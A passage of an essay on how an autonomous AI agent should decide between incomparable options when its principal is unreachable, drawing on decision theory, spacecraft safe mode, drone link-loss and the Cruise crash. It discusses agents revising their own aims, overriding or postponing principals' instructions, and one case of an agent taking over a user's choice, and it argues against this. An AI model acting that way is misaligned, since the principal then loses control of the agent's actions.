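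Critics see the same pattern as a defect. Anders Herlitz examines it in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz (2022). His example is a drinker who can't rank a Bordeaux against either of two white wines, a Pinot Grigio and a better-tasting Chablis. The drinker uses environmental impact as a secondary test, on which the Pinot Grigio does best and the Chablis worst. Applying the test to each pair that taste doesn't settle produces a circular ranking, in which the Chablis beats the Pinot Grigio on taste, the Bordeaux beats the Chablis on impact, and the Pinot Grigio beats the Bordeaux on impact.

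The drinker can break the circle by first discarding the Pinot Grigio, because the Chablis tastes better, and then choosing the Bordeaux. But if the Chablis sells out, the drinker switches to the Pinot Grigio, even though they were never going to order the Chablis. Many theorists think this is irrational, because an option worth choosing from a long list should still be worth choosing when other options are removed. Even so, Herlitz himself has recommended two-step methods for allocating scarce health resources.

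The switch can be explained in the archive case. While A is available, the weightings that put D above B put A above both, so losing A improves D's standing. But an agent that is halfway through copying B should not start again because A has become impossible. It should apply the secondary test once, to choose a plan, and then follow the status quo rule.

Even if the agent has no hidden ranking, its choices may have the same effect as one. If a thousand archives used this test with the same scores, every one of them would keep the survey records and lose the recordings. The agent's lack of preference would be little comfort to the people whose voices are on those recordings.

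### Drawing lots

In "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, Winter 1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, which is deciding for a reason, from *picking*. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans, who has no reason to take one can over another and just takes one. People do this constantly, and life in a commercial society would be much harder if they looked for a reason every time.

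However, the soup cans are tied, while A and B are incomparable. The example supports picking in the archive case only because the agent, like the shopper, has no reasons left for choosing one option over the other.

Picking need not be random. An agent that always took the first option on its list would be picking, but it would favour whichever collection came first in the alphabet. A lottery avoids this bias by giving the people who depend on each collection an equal chance, and it takes almost no time. Recording the result as "B, by lot" can hardly mislead anyone, whereas the curator may read "4.8 beat 4.4" as a judgement about the collections.

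A lottery between A and B may also be a better compromise than D. If the agent gave A three chances in seven and B four, the average score would be exactly 6 at every weight, against 5 for D. Levi reports Walley's point that their two standards permit the same choices once an agent can choose lotteries among its options. Levi replies that such lotteries are usually unavailable, but this reply is weaker for machines than for people, because a computer can nearly always generate a random number. Still, the average applies only before the draw, and philosophers dispute whether it makes the lottery better than D.

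If an agent picking at random lists two nearly identical ways of copying the recordings as separate options, copying them gets two chances in three instead of one in two. If it can draw again when it dislikes the result, it is effectively choosing the result itself. The agent should therefore record the options and their chances first, take the random number from a source it doesn't control, and draw only once.

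The main objection to drawing lots is that it seems wrong when the stakes are high. Bales and colleagues describe someone who can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche. Tossing a coin might seem to treat the choice between parents like a choice between soup cans. Chang has a related worry, that an arbitrary selection in a hard choice leaves something unresolved. Herlitz adds that "nothing else was better" is a weaker justification than "this was at least as good as everything else", which the agent could say if the options were tied.

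These are good reasons to look hard for a relevant difference before drawing lots, but they don't show that another fallback would be better. In the same example, the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not to relatives of avalanche victims. A secondary test could use that to break the deadlock in favour of saving the father. Most people would probably find that more offensive than a coin toss, because it gives a trivial fact too much weight. If the agent has looked for a serious reason and found none, a lottery at least treats the two claims as equally strong.

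Wang takes a middle position, holding that picking is entirely appropriate between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona but often seems unfitting in a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. The archive case falls between these two. The permanent loss makes a lottery uncomfortable, but the agent has only minutes to think.

### Why optimising agents miss hard choices

An agent can't use any of these rules unless it recognises that its options are incomparable. Ullmann-Margalit's *Difficult Choices* (2007) argues that standard rational choice theory leaves no room for choices that are difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some quantity, the only difficulty is working out which option has the most of it. Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, applies a similar argument to AI.

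Designers usually give an agent several objectives in one of two ways. One is to combine them in a single weighted score. With *w* fixed at 0.45, for example, A scores 5.6 and B scores 6.3, so the agent copies B and gets no sign that the choice was hard. Wang's example is a self-driving car that chooses a path by adding up terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives well in tests, and nobody claims that the weights express the correct view of how to distribute risk.

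The other method is *Pareto optimisation*, which lists every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. The list would include A, B and D, as well as the copy of the recordings without the catalogue, which scores slightly higher than A for cultural worth but ranks below A at every weight the curator allows. A Pareto list therefore includes options that are plainly worse than others, and pairs that are exactly tied, so being on the list doesn't show that two options are incomparable.

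Measuring how unsure the agent is doesn't help either, because an agent that gives A and B a 50% chance each may lack information or may rate them as tied.

Large language models complicate the argument, because they can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that a model comparing Lisbon with Barcelona is predicting what a decision-maker would write and has no objectives of its own at stake. He adds that even if we treat such models as decision-makers, the existing studies don't separate incomparable options from tied or uncertain ones.

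That seems too pessimistic about what an agent could do with the right information. A language model with access to a computer could score A and B at *w* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.7 and report that the order reverses. Wang's argument is convincing for agents that have only one score. For the archive's agent, the harder problem is finding out which weights the curator permits.

Wang argues that an agent that can't recognise hard choices creates three problems. Designers can't align it with values that can't be traded off at an exact rate. People may distrust it, much as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his decision easy. And it will misread people's choices, because it can't tell a preference from an arbitrary pick. Benavoli and colleagues find the same fault in the data that developers use for alignment, because people generally have to state a preference between two options when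 the data is collected. Wang doubts that most people could report incomparability if asked, because they would have to tell it apart from indifference and uncertainty. Wang also worries that relying on experts would be undemocratic. A simpler question might avoid the difficulty, since the curator can say whether slightly better sound would change their mind without knowing the word "incomparable".

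Wang concedes that ordinary software has never recognised hard choices either, and that people have been content to use it. But AI agents now do more kinds of work with less supervision.

Wang proposes using the panel of reward models with different weights, whose scores conflict when a choice is hard. The agent must not let the models vote or average their scores, because that would produce a single ranking again. The panel resembles *robust optimisation*, in which engineers assume that one weighting is correct but unknown, and so plan for a range of them. Wang, however, assumes that no weighting is uniquely correct.

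Wang describes a minimal panel of two models. At the archive, models with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would be enough to detect that A and B are incomparable, but not to carry out Levi's first stage. If D scored 6.1 at every weight, both models would rank it below another option, yet it would come first at *w* = 0.5. Levi avoids this error by requiring that any average of two permissible views also be permissible. A panel therefore needs models in the middle of the range as well as at its ends, or a program that checks the whole range.

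### Whether the machine should settle the choice itself

Wang distinguishes three possible responses to a hard choice that an agent has recognised. A person can decide, the machine can pick arbitrarily, or the machine can *resolve* the choice by revising its aims until it prefers one option.

Asking a person often fails in fast settings. Suppose a self-driving car selects a path ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If one selection in a thousand were hard, the car would have to ask its passenger 36 questions an hour, and each would need an answer within a fraction of a second. Wang expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses.

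People can sometimes choose a rule instead of deciding each case. One of Wang's examples is a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Under one policy, a patient's priority is their medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The researchers plotted the policies' trade-offs between total deaths and regional fairness, and left the choice of policy to the people responsible. Once they have chosen, a program can rank the patients for each liver without asking anyone. The archive's agent has no such rule, so it can only pick or resolve.

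To resolve a choice in Wang's sense, an agent must change through deliberation. Sartre's student would have remade himself by deliberating and deciding to join the Free French, but not by tossing a coin. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI change itself in this way. Some systems modify their own reward models, but they follow procedures that people designed for human purposes.

Wang is undecided about whether developers should try to build such an ability. The main reason to do so is that there may be cases in which nobody can be asked and a random pick would be inappropriate. Accountability might be another reason. A lottery breaks the link between what goes on inside an agent and what it does, so an AI would have to resolve its hard choices itself for anyone to hold it responsible for them. Wang admits that most philosophers seem sceptical about holding AIs responsible. Accountability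 also matters less at the archive, where the curator and the software's developers can answer for the decision to use a lottery.

The reasons against are more immediate. An agent that can change its aims may change them in ways its designers didn't intend. It would need to change them only within limits, but Wang warns that the line between that and full autonomy may be fine. Its behaviour would also become harder to interpret. And perhaps people should make some trade-offs themselves, even if a machine could make them well.

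The last reason seems decisive in the archive case. Suppose the agent reflected on the value of unheard voices and came to treat every *w* below 0.55 as unreasonable. It would then prefer A, and the choice would no longer be hard for the agent, but the curator's range would still run from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent would have settled its own conflict and applied the result to someone else's collections. Using a lottery is more modest because it leaves the curator's aims unchanged.

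In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't settle hard choices the way people do. On Chang's account, people settle them by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to favour it. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare this to making a promise or passing a motion at a meeting, which takes a certain standing as well as the right words. A robot can select an option, but it has no such standing, so its selection creates no new reason for anyone.

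They doubt that designers can make the commitment on a robot's behalf. A robot programmed always to favour recordings would not recognise the choice between A and B as hard, and it might face a new hard choice between the recordings and an improved copy of the survey records. Designers may also lack the authority, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. Users can adjust a robot's settings, but hard choices may arise with the settings too. To settle each case as it arises, a user would have to control the robot remotely, which would limit its autonomy.

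This argument is stronger against designers than against principals, who have the standing to decide in advance. A curator can also authorise an agent to select one of several acceptable options, much as an employer lets a clerk choose a supplier without remaking the employer's values. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest, as an idea that deserves a closer look, that a robot might treat the remaining options as good enough, "flip a coin" and move on. An agent can do that on the principal's authority, without making a commitment of its own.

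## How the rules are combined in machines that lose contact

A lottery is only one of the rules a curator might authorise, and the rules can conflict. Suppose the curator once wrote "recordings first", the agent is already copying the survey records (B), and the recovery firm can keep the drive working until morning (W) for a fee the curator has approved. To follow the guidance, the agent would switch to the oral recordings (A). To follow the status quo rule, it would finish B, and to keep the choice open, it would call the firm. If the agent may decide which rule takes priority, it can pick whichever of these results it prefers.

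Engineers have long had to set such priorities for spacecraft, drones and driverless cars, which must sometimes act before anyone can answer. Nearly all of these cases involve faults or uncertainty rather than incomparable values. When a valve sticks, a signal disappears or a car can't tell what it has hit, an operator with better information would usually know what to do. Better information wouldn't help an operator rank two incomparable options, so these cases offer no evidence about which one to take. They do show how designers decide in advance which response comes first and what may override it, and what happens when a machine misreads its situation.

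### Spacecraft safe mode

A distant spacecraft can't wait for advice in a fast emergency. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, the probe that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operated at Saturn from 2004 to 2017. Cassini's signals took well over an hour to reach Earth, so if a valve had failed to close, the pressure in its tanks could have become catastrophic before the readings arrived.

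Even so, JPL prefers to leave faults to people. According to NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the laboratory's practice, a spacecraft should respond by itself only if the ground team can't practically do so or if the fault needs action within two weeks. For faults too complex for the software to diagnose, the usual response is *safe mode*, which works roughly as follows:

1. The spacecraft stops the sequence of commands it was carrying out.
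2. It switches off its instruments and anything else it doesn't need.
3. It turns to an orientation that keeps its temperature within limits.
4. It switches to a low-gain antenna, which is slower but needs less precise aiming, and sets up radio links in both directions.
5. It waits for engineers to find the fault and send new commands.

The spacecraft should be able to stay like this for about two weeks. If its aims conflict, protecting the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then sending data. Because this ranking is set before any conflict arises, it is the kind of standing guidance the archive's curator could have written.

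Safe mode gains time only because the spacecraft doesn't deteriorate while it waits. NASA defines a safe state as one that needs no immediate commands, and requires it to be "power-positive", so that the batteries don't run down. Doing nothing at the archive (N) fails an equivalent test, since the drive will have failed by 02:40. W passes if the firm can keep the drive running until the curator arrives.

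Some manoeuvres can't be postponed. When Cassini reached Saturn, it had to fire its main engine for about an hour and a half to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it had stopped halfway to await instructions, it would have flown past undamaged and never returned. NASA's guide therefore reverses the usual priority during such events, giving orbit insertion as its example. Completing the manoeuvre on time takes priority over the spacecraft's safety until the manoeuvre is done. If a fault interrupts a critical sequence, Morgan writes, the sequence pauses until the fault response finishes, then continues. According to NASA's guidance on flight software, a spacecraft with a spare computer may even ignore the failed one and carry on.

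This exception makes sense because, on any reasonable view of the mission's purpose, an engine with only a 60% chance of finishing the burn would still have been better than certain failure to enter orbit. Safe mode is a bad option during orbit insertion for the same reason that N is a bad option at the archive. But Cassini didn't have to compare these options on arrival, because engineers had already marked the sequence as critical.

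Where a false alarm could trigger a severe response, such as an irreversible hardware swap or the cancellation of a critical sequence, NASA requires two independent detections to agree before the spacecraft acts. After safe mode cancels an ordinary sequence, the spacecraft must not restart it by itself. It keeps a time-stamped record so that people can reconstruct what happened and decide what to do next.

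Cassini had a separate procedure for silence from Earth. It carried a countdown timer, usually set to several days, which restarted whenever a command arrived. If the timer reached zero, the spacecraft would assume that it could no longer receive commands, enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for the ground team to make contact. If that failed, it would swap one group of radio components after another, pausing for five to seven hours each time, and finally switch to its backup computer and begin again. Other fault responses eventually switched themselves off, but this one would repeat until a command got through. When the 60-second timer in Claude Code ran out, the agent took over the user's choice, whereas Cassini was designed to try to repair the connection. An archive agent should likewise keep trying to reach the curator and the deputy after it has started on a fallback.

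### Drones that lose their link

A drone has *lost its link* when it stops receiving its operator's control signal. Operators normally choose the response before take-off. The drone can hold its position, return to its launch point or land where it is. (A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it holds by circling.) Each response is dangerous in some places:

| Response | Suits | Can do harm |
|---|---|---|
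| Hold | A brief loss of signal, with plenty of battery | When the battery is low or other aircraft need the airspace |
| Return | A clear route to a fixed launch point | Under a bridge, or if the operator launched from a boat that has since moved |
| Land | Open ground, or a landing already under way | Over water, traffic or a crowd |

What the drone should do also depends on the stage of flight. Ten seconds after take-off, it can come back down. On its final approach, it should usually finish landing, because climbing away to hold would add risk for no benefit.

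In flight, the three responses often form a sequence with deadlines. Suppose a drone is 3 km from home, flies at 10 metres a second and has eight minutes of battery left, and the operator wants to keep one minute in reserve. The return takes five minutes, so the drone can hold for at most two minutes to wait for the signal to come back. If a headwind cuts its speed to 6 metres a second, the return takes over eight minutes, and the drone should immediately look for somewhere to land. The calculation is similar to the one for the archive's reply cut-off.

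In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, a report on a NATO workshop, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expect most mobile platforms to have trouble staying connected. They argue that if a function needs a connection, designers must fit it to the communications and timescale it will face. For a drone, this means attaching conditions to the preset response instead of relying on a single default. A preset response also lets other pilots and air traffic controllers know in advance where the drone will go, an advantage that matters less at the archive.

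### The minimal risk condition

Waiting is riskier for driverless cars than for drones or spacecraft, because a car that stops in a live lane becomes an obstacle. Their usual fallback is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a term from J3016, the vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this is a "stable stopped" state that lowers the risk of a crash but, despite its name, need not minimize it.

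A draft UN regulation on automated driving uses a more modest name, the *mitigated risk condition*. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. It would require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and to monitor them on the road (UN News, 2026). Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car in this condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The guidance does not specify how the car should reach this condition, because that depends on the situation and on what the car can still do.

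That flexibility is sensible, but it means that reaching the end state is only weak evidence of safety. SAE pointed out in *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft's reporting rules, that the text doesn't require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place or when conflicts occur on the way. A car could therefore meet the definition after doing serious harm, as one already had in San Francisco.

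### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her, stopping 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

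The car was following a plausible plan. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases it would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay put. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation it had commissioned, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. They found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. The car was also already in the outermost lane, which it was heading for, but its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly.

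The vehicle never detected that it was dragging a woman, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a fault. Otherwise, Koopman writes, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. They had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet, so a short pause would probably have let them keep the car where it was. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move quickly because the company had been criticised when its cars got stranded in the street. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still.

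Pulling over was safe only if the car had identified the collision correctly. The choice involved no conflict of values, since nobody who knew where the pedestrian was would have moved the car to clear a lane. NASA's guide requires that, outside critical events, a spacecraft that enters a fault response by mistake not be endangered by it. Pulling over fails the equivalent test for cars. Suppose that clearing the lane gains 1 point and dragging a person loses 10,000. Moving is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below about one in 10,000, and a car that has just hit an unidentified object cannot establish that.

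But waiting isn't always the safer mistake. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars did harm by stopping at junctions to wait for an answer. A designer has to consider what effect each default will have when the machine is wrong about where it is or what has just happened.

### A candidate order

These cases suggest an order that an agent could use when its principal can't be reached:

1. Remove the dominated options.
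2. Follow standing guidance that clearly covers the conflict and is still in force.
3. If there is none, buy time, as long as this stays within a limit the principal has set and will last until someone can decide.
4. If that is impossible, keep the present plan, provided that it is undominated and at least one permitted weighting puts it first.
5. If there is no such plan, apply a secondary test that the principal has approved, or draw lots.
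6. Record the choice for review.

Guidance comes before buying time because the principal has already answered the question, perhaps to avoid being asked again. Buying time comes before the status quo because the agent's starting point may be an accident, while waiting lets the principal choose. The status quo comes before the secondary test because an agent that abandons a plan over a tie-break wastes work and may end up with something worse than it had. The agent should go through the list once and return to it only if the facts change, for example if the curator replies or an option disappears.

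| Situation at the archive | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The curator wrote "recordings first" | Standing guidance | A |
| No ranking, but the recovery firm is within the approved limit | Buying time | W |
| No ranking or recovery firm, and the agent is copying the survey records | Status quo | B |
| No ranking or recovery firm, and the agent is making poor copies of both (D) | Secondary test or lot | A or B |
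| No ranking or recovery firm, and the agent has not started | Secondary test or lot | A or B |

The fourth row assumes that the curator accepts the weighted sum. Otherwise D may deserve to stay.

In the opening example, where all three rules disagree, the agent follows the ranking and switches to A, but this choice depends on the time. At 02:05 the agent can still finish the recordings, which take 30 minutes. By 02:20 it can't, and W is then the only way to do what the curator asked, because it keeps the recordings readable until morning.

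### When guidance demands an irreversible step

Suppose that on another night the agent has copied every readable file from a failing drive. A specialist might be able to repair the few damaged files that remain. The curator has told the agent to wipe failing drives because they may hold confidential interviews. The agent could instead switch the drive off, leave it in a locked room and ask at 08:00.

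Under the candidate order, the agent should wipe the drive. The best argument for doing so is that the curator knew wiping was permanent and asked for it anyway. If an agent postponed every irreversible instruction, its principal could never rely on it to carry one out. The engine burn at Saturn was irreversible too, and engineers worked hard to make sure the spacecraft wouldn't delay it.

However, if the agent waits, the curator can still wipe the drive in the morning, whereas wiped files can't be brought back. Let *p* be the chance that the curator would cancel the instruction on hearing about the damaged files, *L* the value of those files and *d* the harm from a few hours' delay. Waiting is better on average if *pL* is greater than *d*. If the files are worth 4 points and the delay costs 0.1, waiting is better when the chance of a change of mind is above 2.5%.

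That threshold is so low that it undermines the argument. An agent can nearly always imagine a 2.5% chance that its principal would reconsider, so it would end up treating every permanent instruction as a suggestion. It would do better to look at the wording. "Wipe failing drives at once" rules out a delay, and the agent should obey. If the instruction is "Wipe failing drives before disposal", the agent can lock the drive away until morning and still be following it. The curator's wording is less clear, and the agent can reasonably wait a few hours, provided the locked room protects the interviews.

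In every version, the agent should follow NASA's precaution for severe responses and get two independent signs that it has the right drive and that the drive is failing. Otherwise, a single faulty sensor could cause it to destroy something.

### When a reversible step disturbs the status quo

The order is also open to dispute when the agent has to change something to delay a decision. Suppose a woman emails the archive at 23:00 to complain that an interview with her late father is online without his consent. The curator cares about both public access and the people in the interviews, and some permitted weightings favor access while others favor the people. The agent can hide the page until 08:00 and restore it with one click, or leave it up.

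Under the candidate order, the agent hides the page. A reader who finds the interview missing can come back tomorrow, but the archive can't retrieve a copy that a stranger downloads overnight. Hiding the page reduces the possible harm overnight and leaves the curator free to publish or withdraw it in the morning.

A defender of the status quo would reply that the curator published the interview and that one unverified email shouldn't undo this. If a complaint were enough to hide a page, anybody could empty the archive's website for a night by sending 500. The curator could prevent that by capping the number of pages the agent may hide. The page stays up if the curator considered the father's consent and decided to publish, because that decision is guidance. If the interview went online in a bulk upload that nobody checked, its presence there is little evidence of what the curator wants.

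The Cruise crash gives a stronger reason for caution about reversible steps. Moving a car a few metres is normally easy to reverse, but it wasn't with a person underneath. An agent should prefer a reversible step to the status quo only if it has good evidence about who the step will affect. If it has just been surprised and can't tell, waiting briefly is usually better, as long as the present state isn't doing harm.

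### The case for a different order, or for none

Safe mode supports putting gaining time before following guidance. Except during critical events, it cancels the spacecraft's stored instructions, even though people wrote them and nobody has withdrawn them, because a serious fault casts doubt on the assumptions behind them. A failing drive might likewise cast doubt on a ranking that the curator wrote in April. If the recovery firm is cheap, the agent could call it, and the curator could confirm at 08:00 whether the recordings are still wanted.

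This is a good argument where the guidance is old or general and waiting does little harm. It is weaker where the guidance addresses the conflict that has arisen. A drive failure is no reason to doubt the instruction "If a drive fails, recordings first". The engineers who let safe mode cancel ordinary sequences also decided which sequences it must leave alone, so the order in which the spacecraft applied its rules was itself standing guidance. A curator who prefers that order can write "call the recovery firm before using this list".

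Others might leave the order to the agent's judgement. The right response for a drone changes between take-off and landing, and the UN guidance leaves open how to reach a safe stop. No list will anticipate everything, and a capable agent may notice what its designers missed. Perhaps the best evidence for judgement is Exponent's conclusion that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating, as the car did when it followed its procedure.

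But the car's procedure already included staying still after some collisions. The car pulled over because it misidentified what it had hit and where, and an agent using its judgement on the same wrong information might well have done the same. The human driver would have been curious about an unexplained bump, and designers can build a similar response into a fixed order of rules by requiring a check before any movement.

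Judgement also makes the agent harder to supervise, because in the opening example it could cite a reasonable rule for choosing A, W or B. The curator would struggle to tell good judgement from a bias towards survey records, particularly after only one night. If the order of the rules is fixed, the curator can see from the record when the agent departed from it.

Even with a fixed order, the agent has much to judge, such as whether an instruction covers the case, whether waiting is safe and whether the present plan can still succeed. It should also be allowed to skip a step, but only when its principal would plainly reject the result. For example, if a drone loses its link under a bridge and the operator's "return" setting would make it climb into the structure, it should hold or land instead and record why it ignored the setting.
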